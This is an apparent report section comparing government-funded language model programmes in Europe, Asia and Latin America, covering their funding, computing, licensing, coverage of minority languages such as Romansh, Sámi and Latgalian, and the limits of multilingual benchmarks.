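A government that funds its own model can prioritise its own languages more easily than a consortium of 20 organisations from nine countries can. It often has its own computing time too, either on a national machine or through its share of a EuroHPC machine that it hosts. Five programmes in four countries use these advantages in different ways.

| Programme | Who leads it | Public support | Machine | Languages | Licence |
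|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Federal research funding | Alps | Over 1,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| ALIA (Spain) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for the government | National, Catalan and EU recovery money | MareNostrum 5 | 35 European languages | Apache 2.0 |
| PLLuM (Poland) | Public research institutes, for the digital ministry | About €8 million for the first two phases | Polish academic machines | Mainly Polish | Differs between versions |
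| Bielik (Poland) | Volunteers and an academic computing centre | Mainly free computing time | Athena and Helios | Mainly Polish | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Three public research organisations | €13.5 million | Snellius | Dutch and English | Paid, with a share for publishers |

### Switzerland: Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build the Apertus language model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. Researchers choose the design, and no ministry sets the languages or the release date. The project's website, *Apertus*, lists the telecoms company Swisscom as a strategic partner.

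The team released the first models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. About 40% of their training text was in languages other than English. For version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, the team continued pre-training these models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The new models can interpret images and speech and take in four times as much text at once.

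Control of a national machine made this much easier. Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU hours for the main runs of version 1.5, but put the project's total allocation at 9 million. At the rental value estimated earlier for Alps's type of chip, the main runs were worth about $2.6 million and the total allocation $11.5 million. OpenEuroLLM's strategic allocation is only slightly larger in hours, and part of it is on much slower chips. The Swiss team also had a reservation that grew from about 150 nodes to 600 as the work expanded. When another project needed all of Alps for two weeks, the Apertus runs continued at night and at weekends.

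Xu and colleagues define full openness as publishing weights, data, code, training recipes and values. For the values, the team wrote a charter of principles and used it to train the smaller model's behaviour. A canton that disagrees with a principle can look it up, change it and retrain the model. ICTjournal's *Un nouveau modèle d’IA européen marche sur les traces d’Apertus* (2026) likens this approach to that of OpenEuroLLM's Prelude. Apertus users must still accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the models.

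The number of languages the models cover is a poor guide to their quality in most of those languages. The instruction examples are concentrated in a few dozen languages, and the team did not test the models in the many smaller ones. In some languages, especially those with little text, the models' output occasionally names another company as their developer. The team found no such statements in its instruction data and suspects that the error comes from web pages and reasoning examples generated by other models.

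*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year but was still weak at key tasks. Downloads are a poor measure of use because they include automated copies. The project is also trying to learn from its users, as commercial developers do, through an agreement with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo. Users can volunteer feedback to the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Other work in 2026 included a set of 16 small models and a version that the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses for translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus.

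### Spain: ALIA and Salamandra

The Spanish government decided to create ALIA, which Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced in January 2025 as a public service. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes it as entirely publicly funded. The centre (BSC) coordinates the work and operates the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. Its models have 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. BSC calls the two smaller ones Salamandra and the largest ALIA-40b.

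By the launch, BSC had been training ALIA-40b for more than eight months and had reached 6.9 trillion tokens, according to Science Business' *BSC*. By the earlier formula, that much training takes about 1.2 million GPU hours at 40% of peak speed. Over eight months, it would have used about 200 GPUs on average, less than 5% of MareNostrum 5. A team with long-term access to a machine can therefore train a fairly large model on a small part of it, whereas winners of EuroHPC awards usually have to finish within a year.

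BSC went on to train the model on a total of 9.83 trillion tokens, according to its model card, reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. For the first 2.4 trillion, the developers halved the amount of English and computer code and doubled the text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque (AlphaNeural, *ALIA 40b*). The model also covers 31 other European languages. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site about public software, describes ALIA as led by Spain but also meant for use elsewhere.

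The regions supply much of the text and expertise. Through the ILENIA project, BSC works with three university centres: HiTZ for Basque, CiTIUS for Galician and CENID for Valencian. The Catalan government supports the models through its language technology programme, Aina. BSC thanks the Parliament of Catalonia, the cultural association Òmnium Cultural and several Catalan news sites, mostly for data and advice. Publishers that might refuse a foreign company may be willing to help a project that serves their own readers.

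The list of Spain's languages is itself political. *First AI language models available in the four official languages* (datos.gob.es, 2025), published on the Spanish government's open data site, names five languages despite its title: Spanish, Catalan, Galician, Valencian and Basque. Linguists generally treat Valencian as a variety of Catalan, but the Valencian region's statute gives it its own name.

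Galicia shows how the arrangement depends on regional politics. The Spanish state gave €3.4 million for the Galician part of ALIA, on which CiTIUS and the Galician Language Institute had worked for three years. In April 2026 María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for AI, promised more and asked the Galician government to contribute. According to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026), she said every other region with its own language had done so. If a region declines, funding for its language depends on the national government's priorities.

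González Veracruz has also said that Spain was the first to offer public, open AI infrastructure, and that ALIA inspired the European Commission's OpenEuroLLM. BigScience had trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, so the claim that Spain was first could hold only for models that a government itself commissioned.

Turning the base model into an assistant has been harder. In December 2025, the government released a version that can hold conversations. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation says in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025) that the model's instruction examples reflect Spanish society and combine human translations with supervised synthetic text. But the July 2026 version, which specialises in calling other software, learned mainly from English examples because good ones in other languages were scarce. BSC wrote some of the examples with the Chinese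 model DeepSeek-V3 and adapted reasoning examples from another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

BSC says it has done little testing of this version outside English and has not yet trained it to handle sensitive requests safely. A Galician town hall would therefore gain less from it than one might expect from the languages in its pre-training data. The work also shows that a project can own its base model and still depend on foreign models for the step that makes it useful. BSC plans to generate more multilingual examples for later releases.

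### Poland: PLLuM and Bielik

Poland has two families of language models, one funded by the government and one built by volunteers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned PLLuM from a group of universities and research institutes led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The ministry provided 14.5 million zloty (about €3.4 million) for the first phase and 19 million zloty (about €4.5 million) for the second. NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity, took over as leader in the second phase.

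The first PLLuM models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, came out in February 2025. Most of the effort went into adapting open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and into having Polish speakers write examples by hand.

PLLuM's team had about 150 billion tokens of Polish text for the versions that allow only non-commercial use. Because of copyright, it judged that it could lawfully train the versions that companies may use freely on only about 28 billion, less than a fifth as much. Polish is not especially short of web text, but a similar cut would leave a Latvian or Maltese team with very little.

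Bielik grew out of SpeakLeash, a volunteer community that began by collecting Polish text. Its members train the models with Cyfronet, the academic computing centre of the AGH University in Kraków, on the centre's Athena and Helios supercomputers. The first Bielik, with 7 billion parameters, appeared in 2024, and later ones range from 1.5 to 11 billion. They are also adapted from foreign models, mostly Mistral's, and their licence allows commercial use. The main public contribution is computing time, so the state spends far less directly on Bielik than on PLLuM. The engineers' employers or the volunteers themselves provide the engineering time.

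Ministry funding pays for the support, security checks and someone to answer for mistakes that officials need and volunteers cannot easily supply. The ministry can also test PLLuM in its own offices. NASK is preparing a legal assistant for civil servants. Its tools for searching the law and removing personal details from documents were ready by late September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie* (2026). Volunteers can release a new model without a contract or a minister's approval, but they may lose interest or take jobs elsewhere. Cyfronet's computers support both efforts, so the two teams share some costs and can compare their results.

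NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, expected a PLLuM model that understands images in the context of Polish culture before the end of 2026 (Forsal.pl, *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku*, 2026). Cyfronet's director, Marek Magryś, argues for national models partly on similar grounds. In an interview published on 1 December, he discusses the confusion of Silesian dumplings with Italian gnocchi (Rotkiewicz, *Po co Polsce własny model AI?*, 2026). He also argues that access to ChatGPT does not make Poland independent, whereas anyone can download Bielik or PLLuM and run it on their own hardware.

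Independence is a stronger argument for national models than cultural knowledge. *Benchmark PUMA* (Wilkowski, October 2026) discusses a test of 900 tasks on Polish history, culture and daily life, some of them involving pictures or sound. The leading general models did fairly well, while the Polish models could attempt only some categories and did poorly in those. Wilkowski concludes that tuning a model to Polish culture is not enough, and asks whether public money should go to specialised models for administration, research and museums instead of general-purpose ones. NASK's legal assistant is already a partial example of this approach, although it is built on a general model.

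### The Netherlands: GPT-NL

The Dutch programme, GPT-NL, is designed around the rights of the people who wrote its training text. Three public organisations announced it in November 2023: the applied research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities. The economics ministry gave them €13.5 million. They train the model from scratch on Snellius, the national supercomputer that SURF runs in Amsterdam.

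A forensic institute has reason to want such a model because it cannot send evidence in a criminal case to a foreign service, and it may have to explain in court where a tool came from. The partners therefore set out to use only text they have a clear right to use, and not to scrape the web without permission.

The GPT-NL team spent well over a year finding suitable collections, negotiating with owners and cleaning the text before large-scale training began in 2025. Dutch has plenty of web text, but the team decided against the usual, quicker method of collecting everything and removing pages on request. In the summer of 2025, the Dutch news publishers' association, NDP Nieuwsmedia, and the news agency ANP agreed to provide their archives. Users will pay for licences, and the publishers will receive part of the income.

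Hypothetically, if 300 organisations each paid €10,000 a year and the publishers received half, the publishers would share €1.5 million. Divided among 30 publishers, that is €50,000 each, perhaps enough for one journalist's salary. For a large newspaper, the deal would be valuable mainly because it would set a precedent that developers pay.

The income also depends on customers choosing a paid model when Apertus and EuroLLM are free and can generate Dutch text. Some public bodies will probably pay for a model with a clean legal record, but start-ups have less reason to. In Norway, rightsholders negotiated payment with the government, so their income presumably does not depend on model sales.

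GPT-NL cannot be fully open, because its developers may not republish the newspapers in its training data. The Swiss team instead uses only text that others can download and removes sites that opted out, so its models are trained on almost no paywalled newspaper archives. Norway's experiment suggests that such archives improve a model, so the Dutch approach may produce better Dutch from the same number of training tokens, though nobody has yet compared the two approaches.

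### Germany, the Nordic countries and smaller programmes

Germany's main national project, Soofi, trains its models on Deutsche Telekom's commercial AI cloud in Munich rather than on a public supercomputer. The economics ministry funds the project with EU recovery money, and the German AI Association coordinates nine research institutes and companies. The consortium presented its first model, Soofi S, in June 2026. The press release, reposted by Design And Reuse as *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, describes the model as a technical foundation for industry, not another general chatbot.

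Renting chips avoids queues and application deadlines, so companies and ministries may find it easier than waiting months for a EuroHPC decision. Soofi S activates only a tenth of its parameters for each token, so its main training run would take about 230,000 B200 chip-hours at 26% of peak speed. That would cost about $670,000 at the rental price used earlier, excluding trial runs. But the consortium trained Soofi S mainly on English and German, so the model does little for languages that the market neglects.

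| Country | Model | Main languages | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Poro 34B | Finnish, English | From scratch | 34 billion |
| Finland | Viking | Nordic languages, English | From scratch | 7, 13 and 33 billion |
| Norway | NorMistral 11B | Norwegian, Northern Sámi | Mistral | 11 billion |
| Germany | Soofi S | English, German | From scratch | 30 billion, 3 billion active |
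| Greece | Llama-Krikri | Greek, English | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Bulgaria | BgGPT | Bulgarian, English | Gemma 2 | 2.6, 9 and 27 billion |
| Italy | Minerva | Italian, English | From scratch | Up to 7 billion |
| Portugal | Amália | European Portuguese | EuroLLM | 9 billion |
| Slovenia | GaMS | Slovene, English | Gemma 2 | 9 and 27 billion |

The countries that trained models from scratch had a widely spoken language, a large supercomputer or both. Italy has Leonardo and about 60 million speakers, and Finland hosts LUMI. Greece, Bulgaria and Slovenia adapted American models, which saves most of the computing but makes each new version depend on what Meta or Google releases and on the licence terms. Portugal's government set aside €5.5 million for Amália, whose developers avoided that dependence by starting from EuroLLM, a base model that other public projects had already paid for. They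 could concentrate on the difference between European and Brazilian Portuguese, which matters to Portuguese schools and offices. General models often get it wrong because Brazilian text is far more plentiful.

Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Finland's Poro 34B and Viking models from scratch, but the developers of the next generation, Poro 2, adapted Llama 3.1 instead. As of March 2026, OpenEuroLLM planned further Poro models. The American company AMD now owns Silo AI, one of the main developers of Finland's best-known models. The published weights remain available to everyone, whatever AMD decides about future models.

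### Languages without a state of their own

Programmes that start from a state's main language may leave out other languages spoken in the same country, and EU projects don't necessarily cover them. *EuroLLM-22B* lists Catalan, Galician and Norwegian among its 35 languages, but not Basque, Romansh, Sámi or Latgalian. Whether these four get a model depends largely on who can negotiate for them and who holds text in them.

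Basque has the strongest position. It has several hundred thousand speakers, official status in the Basque Country and part of Navarre, a regional government with its own taxes, and a university research centre, HiTZ, that builds models. HiTZ takes part in ALIA and also develops Latxa by adapting foreign models. Basque speakers therefore do not depend on one team or on the Spanish government's priorities.

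**Romansh** is one of Switzerland's four national languages, but has only around 60,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also speak German. It has five regional written varieties and a common written standard. The first version of Apertus translated into Romansh better than comparable models, but often mixed up the varieties. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for the language, had meanwhile commissioned a translation system called Alas from the University of Zurich.

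Xu and colleagues drew on work from Zurich to create training examples that avoid much of the artificial style of translated text. They used a program to identify the variety of each existing Romansh text and a translation system to turn the texts into German. They then trained Apertus to produce the original Romansh from the machine-translated German, so any clumsy wording was in the German and the model learned to write from real Romansh. The team used 5,000 examples for each variety, or 30,000 in all, less than 1% of its instruction data.

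Bilingual speakers then rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh. They gave the new Apertus 77.1 points out of 100 and the old one 51.8, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). The new model had also received much other training, so the back-translated examples may not explain the whole gain. Still, a small language can benefit quickly when a national team works with the language's own organisation. Lia Rumantscha wants to continue with text recognition for printed and handwritten documents, and with voice recordings that could let Apertus speak Romansh.

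**Sámi** is a group of related languages spoken in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. The largest, Northern Sámi, has perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 speakers. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have an elected Sámi parliament, which gives Sámi speakers representation that most small language groups lack. Researchers at the Arctic University in Tromsø have long built Sámi spelling checkers and dictionaries from hand-written grammatical rules, a method that needs far less text than training a language model.

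Norway's programmes include Sámi more than its neighbours' do. University of Oslo researchers added Northern Sámi to the training of NorMistral, and the Norwegian government's agreement with Kopinor covers Sámi as well as Norwegian models. But Kopinor represents authors and publishers, not the Sámi as a people. It can license a novel or a newspaper article but has no obvious authority over a recorded folk story that a community regards as its own. Many Indigenous organisations support principles that call for communities to decide how others use data about them and to share in the benefits. The Norwegian agreement also does not automatically cover Northern Sámi books from a Finnish publisher.

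**Latgalian** has the weakest position of the four. About 165,000 people in Latvia used it every day, according to the 2011 census, several times the number who speak Romansh. Latvian law protects it as a historical variety of Latvian, so it has no separate official status, and its speakers have no parliament or regional government of their own. A language model can easily treat it as misspelled Latvian, and a language filter for web pages can discard it or label it as Latvian. The company Tilde chose to include it among TildeOpen's 34 languages, but a new owner or a later competition with different rules could reverse that choice.

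Publishing a small language's data also means giving up control over it. The Swiss team has released both its Romansh collection and the back-translated examples, so any company can train on them, including the American companies that sovereign models are supposed to make countries less dependent on. This is probably worthwhile for Romansh speakers, because a commercial assistant that writes correct Sursilvan serves them as well as a Swiss one does. A Sámi community that wants to keep some stories out of commercial products might decide differently, but it would need to decide before a national project collects the text, because nobody can recall a public dataset once others have copied it.

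## National and regional programmes outside Europe

Governments outside Europe also fund language models, in ways that European programmes have rarely or never used. Singapore builds on foreign models as a matter of policy. India pays part of the GPU rent of selected companies, and South Korea eliminates competing teams in rounds. A Latin American coalition pools text because it has very little money for computing.

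| Programme | Who chooses the builders | Public money | Computing | Who owns the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | The government named one public institute | S$70 million ($51 million), shared with a second model family | National supercomputer, later also commercial clouds | AI Singapore publishes the weights, subject to the original developers' licences |
| IndiaAI Mission | The government, from 506 proposals | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) for the whole mission | Rented from 15 approved providers | The companies, with a possible state stake; BharatGen's models are public |
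| South Korea's contest | The science ministry, after scoring each round | About 200 billion won ($150 million) at the start | Mostly leased GPUs | The companies, which promised open releases |
| Latam-GPT | Chile's national AI centre leads, and others join | $550,000 | Amazon's cloud | Free to companies and public bodies |

### Singapore: adapting foreign models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). *SEA LLM* (2023), published by the public research agency A*STAR, announced the S$70 million scheme that funds the work. AI Singapore trained the first models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, from scratch in 2023. Since then it has adapted other developers' open-weight models. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Later versions are based on Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss Apertus, and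 *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), released in September, is based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

The government says in IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* that SEA-LION inherits the strengths of the best open models and adds what they lack in regional languages. *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (TechNode, 2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens and that the Singapore version was trained on another 100 billion. By the earlier formula, training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 million hours on H100 GPUs, or about $6 million. Singapore could have paid for that once, but not every time a better foreign model came out. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the Korean office of Singapore's economic development board said Singapore is not a suitable place to develop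 frontier models.

Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. Continued pre-training of AI Singapore's two v4.8 models took about 9,600 GPU hours, worth around $12,000 and equal to a fifth of one Fast Lane award. After this and instruction training, the larger model scored 63.4 on AI Singapore's own regional tests, compared with 49.3 for the Nemotron model it started from.

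AI Singapore inherited Nemotron's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. Singapore also depends on its suppliers for help. Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version, and Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes Google's support for training a Gemma version on Google's cloud. Singapore has moved between American, Chinese and Swiss models, so it can still switch suppliers as long as some of them continue to publish their weights.

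### India: rented GPUs for selected companies

The IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises the price users pay to rent GPUs from companies it has approved. PIB, the government's press office, reported in February 2026 that more than 38,000 GPUs were available at ₹65 (about $0.74) an hour. By August, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the government had chosen 20 model proposals, 12 for large models that handle more than text and 8 for small language models. It had also approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours.

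Accounts of the subsidy for model builders differ. The PIB says support covers up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts it at 100% for foundation models and 40% for other uses. The largest award to a company suggests a rate in between. The start-up Sarvam received ₹987 million (about $11 million) towards 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. That is about ₹55 ($0.62) per available GPU-hour, roughly half the H100 rental value estimated earlier.

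In return for the subsidy, the state can become a shareholder. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may acquire 1–2% of the company, which a funding round was set to value at $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the subsidy. EuroHPC gives small companies free supercomputer hours without asking for shares, so European taxpayers gain nothing directly if one of them becomes valuable.

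A government can hold shares in a company without the company's models being public. Sarvam at first made no commitment to open its models. It promised to do so only after the founder of another Indian software company asked why taxpayers were funding closed models. It launched models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

BharatGen, a non-profit consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has a mandate to cover India's languages. It releases its models as public goods that courts, hospitals and banks can run on their own machines. Reports put its grant from the IndiaAI Mission at ₹9 billion to ₹9.9 billion. *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* says the consortium will also have 13,642 GPUs for a year. Run continuously, these would supply about 120 million GPU hours, more than the EU's half of JUPITER can in a year. They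 are also over a third of the GPUs the mission had in February, so the mission concentrates its computing even though it spreads its money among 20 projects. BharatGen plans models with up to a trillion parameters, but Param2, which it presented in February, has 17 billion.

Sarvam's business became a political issue in November 2026, after the company began selling access to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said it runs this service on privately financed GPUs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the policy more than the company, arguing that India selects champions without creating the wider industry around them and so leaves them to find income where they can. Business Standard's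 *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask defence and aerospace organisations to prefer Indian models, which could create customers for them. The government launched another set of models, Chariot-1, on 26 November.

### South Korea: a contest in rounds

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage to build a national model. It planned to drop one team every six months until two remained, and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The programme compares finished models, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user ratings, whereas the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge judged proposals once and then left the winners to work.

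Each team in the second round had 768 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"*. Over six months, these could do as much arithmetic as 7.6 million H100 hours, just under the generous estimate of what EUROPA's prize provides in a whole year.

The first round, in January 2026, eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI fell short on benchmarks. Naver Cloud passed them, but had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers. Alibaba's licence allowed this. However, the ministry required teams to train their weights from scratch on their own data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

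Naver replied that it had its own encoder and could swap it in. Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports that some people in the industry also pointed out that the July 2025 guidelines asked for domestic design and pre-training but did not explicitly require every part to be built from scratch. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that the right to change and run a model independently is what matters. Another professor, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University, defends the ministry because it wants the model for critical national infrastructure.

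One professor uses sovereignty to mean legal control, and the other uses it to mean the ability to build. Naver already had legal control over its copy of the encoder. The ministry's rule makes sense if the aim is to build skills, but a borrowed encoder is little evidence of whether Naver's engineers can train a language model, which is the harder part. Under the same rule, Latam-GPT and every SEA-LION model since the first generation would be ineligible.

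The ministry then looked for a replacement. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had failed to enter the contest in 2025, all declined, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the place. In August 2026 Motif was also eliminated, although it had the highest score of the four teams on an outside benchmark index. That index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, according to Han's *Second Round of Dokpamo* (2026), which uses the contest's Korean nickname. Motif finished with 65.8 points, compared with a four-team average of 68.9. It scored 2.1 points above average on benchmarks, but 1.7 below average with experts and 3.5 below with users. The ministry called the gaps very small, so a slightly different weighting could have kept Motif in.

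By the autumn the ministry doubted the format. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), vice-minister Ryu Je-myung says companies and experts agreed that resources had to be concentrated, because about 1,000 GPUs per team could not close the gap with frontier models. He calls it unrealistic to compete equally with American companies and aims for the level of the best Chinese open models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) divides the planned 4.7 trillion won into 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs and 800 billion for data. The state would invest the money as equity, and companies would have to match it.

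The budget that South Korea's parliament passed on 2 December includes 4.6 trillion won for a new programme to build a top-level model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The existing sovereign model contest continues, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in February 2027. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Seong-yeop Lee asks why anyone would use the contest's models if the new programme produces a better one.

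The contest fell short of its target, which was 95% of the best American model's score. In November a ministry official cited an index on which the best American model scored 63, the best Chinese one 60 and the best South Korean one 47, according to 안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. Meeting the target would take about 60 points. The contest did produce several teams that can train a large model, and its organisers can compare them on more than their proposals. But it made companies with capable engineers unwilling to take part again, since a public elimination can look like a judgement on their technology.

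### Latin America: shared text and little computing

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports that the project involves 15 countries, 33 institutional alliances and more than 200 collaborators. Participants gathered over eight terabytes of material and adapted Llama 3.1 into a 70-billion-parameter model.

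CENIA and the region's development bank, CAF, paid $550,000 for the work, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as the Apertus team did, would cost about $5.6 million at the rental price used earlier, ten times the whole budget. The coalition therefore had little choice but to adapt a foreign model, and it chose to focus on text that its members could supply and Meta had not collected. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* warns that such a model still inherits the cultural assumptions of the original.

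A professor at the University of Chile told AFP that Latam-GPT's tiny budget left it "no chance" against the major models. Its supporters have the narrower aim of a free model that covers regional idioms and institutions, and one Chilean company planned to use it for customer service. But Latam-GPT is based on Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so it was already behind when Chile launched it in February 2026. Further training was due to run on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá. Gabriel Boric, the president who launched Latam-GPT, had left office by June, so the next version needs the support of a government that did not start the project.

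### Languages the programmes leave out

A language's place in these programmes depends less on how many people speak it than on whether the funding government has a reason to include it. In the training mixture for Singapore's SEA-LION v4.8, instruction data in Tamil had a weight of 10, the same as Indonesian. Tamil is spoken mainly in India and Sri Lanka, but it is also one of Singapore's four official languages. Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia but is not the national language there, apparently had a weight of 0.25. Khmer and Lao are the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, to which Singapore's government is not accountable. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the Gemma-based version of SEA-LION v4 received extra training in both languages, while the Qwen-based version received it in neither. The v4.8 mixture had no dedicated Filipino text.

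India's Constitution names 22 scheduled languages, and BharatGen covers all of them. The list includes Sanskrit, which about 25,000 people gave as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, but excludes Bhili, which about 10 million gave. However, a fixed list protects small scheduled languages such as Bodo from being dropped from the next version of a model, which Khmer speakers cannot count on.

UNESCO classes Jeju, the traditional speech of Jeju Island, as critically endangered, but South Korea's contest gives no separate credit for it. Latam-GPT's text is mostly Spanish and Portuguese, and Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* mentions plans to add Indigenous languages later. Quechua has millions of speakers, but they live mainly in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, while the project is led from Chile.

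Computing costs explain little of why some languages are missing, since a training run like SEA-LION v4.8's costs only thousands of dollars. These languages need someone to collect text, write tests and insist on including them each time the developers change the base model.

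## How well the models perform in small languages

Publicly funded European models translate about as well as the best open-weight models of similar size, and TildeOpen makes fewer language mistakes in Latvian and Estonian than the models its developers compared it with. All of them do worse than the leading open-weight models on knowledge and problem-solving. Commercial models probably do better still, but few researchers have tested public and commercial models side by side. The tests are also weakest in the smallest languages.

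### The main tests

Developers mostly rely on a few collections of questions that exist in many languages.

| Test | What the model does | Source of the items | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Reads a short passage and picks one of four answers | Human translations from English | 122 language varieties |
| Global MMLU | Answers exam questions in subjects from law to medicine | Human and machine translations of an American test | 42 |
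| INCLUDE | Answers exam questions | Local school, university and licensing exams | 44 |
| MultiBLiMP | Picks the grammatical sentence from a pair | A program that alters sentences from annotated text | 101 |
| FLORES | Translates sentences from news, travel and children's articles | Professional translations from English | About 200 |
| EuroEval | Does several tasks in each language, such as reading, grammar and summarising | A mixture of native and translated tests | European |

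FLORES covers Latvian, Icelandic, Irish, Maltese and Basque, and Belebele covers all of these except Irish. Of the two knowledge tests, Global MMLU covers none of them and INCLUDE covers only Basque. A high average on the knowledge tests is therefore no evidence of how well a model performs in Latvian or Irish.

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ published an article on a grammar test by researchers in Limerick and Cork, which uses sentence pairs as MultiBLiMP does. An invented item in the same style, on the genitive case, would be:

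- *Seo hata an fhir.* ("This is the man's hat.")
- *Seo hata an fear.*

The second sentence is wrong because *fear* ("man") must change its form to show possession. Researchers can give a chatbot both sentences and ask which is correct, as the Irish team did. With a base model, they can count the item as correct if the model gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. Guessing gives a score of 50%, compared with 25% on a test with four options.

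A sentence can be translated correctly in more than one way, so researchers usually score translations with COMET, a model trained on human ratings that compares each translation with the original and a professional translation. COMET is based on a Meta model trained on about 100 languages, including Irish but not Maltese, so its scores are a poor measure of translation quality in Maltese.

### Why scores can mislead

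Machine translation is the cheapest way to make a test for a small language, but it can mistranslate questions. In an invented example, a question about seals, the animals, might become one about *innsigli*, the Icelandic word for the seal on a letter. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, found that those built from unchecked machine translations or synthetic questions commonly contain severely flawed items. Tests that people had written or translated were clearly better.

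Flawed questions also make differences between models look smaller. Suppose bad translation makes 15% of the questions on a four-option test unanswerable, so that every model has to guess. A model that can answer 80% of the sound questions then scores about 72%, and one that can answer 60% scores about 55%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.

Even a perfectly translated test covers the same subjects as the original. Global MMLU found that 28% of the questions sampled from the American test required knowledge of a particular culture. INCLUDE avoids this problem by using local exams, but its scores are hard to compare across languages. A model may do better in Basque than in Estonian only because the Basque exams were easier.

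*IRLBench* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2025) tests models on questions from the Leaving Certificate, Ireland's final school exam, in parallel Irish and English versions. Because the questions are the same, a lower score in Irish shows the effect of the language. The test also requires written answers, which makes guessing much harder.

Test questions can leak into training text because many tests are on the public web. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of a test and can solve 60% of the rest, it scores 64% instead of 60%. Aksenova and colleagues reduced this risk for their small model, MiniLingua, by removing training documents whose wording overlapped too much with test items. A filter like this would miss an English test question that someone had machine-translated into Estonian for training.

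Belebele has 900 questions per language, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. A one-point difference between two models in Latvian may therefore be due to chance.

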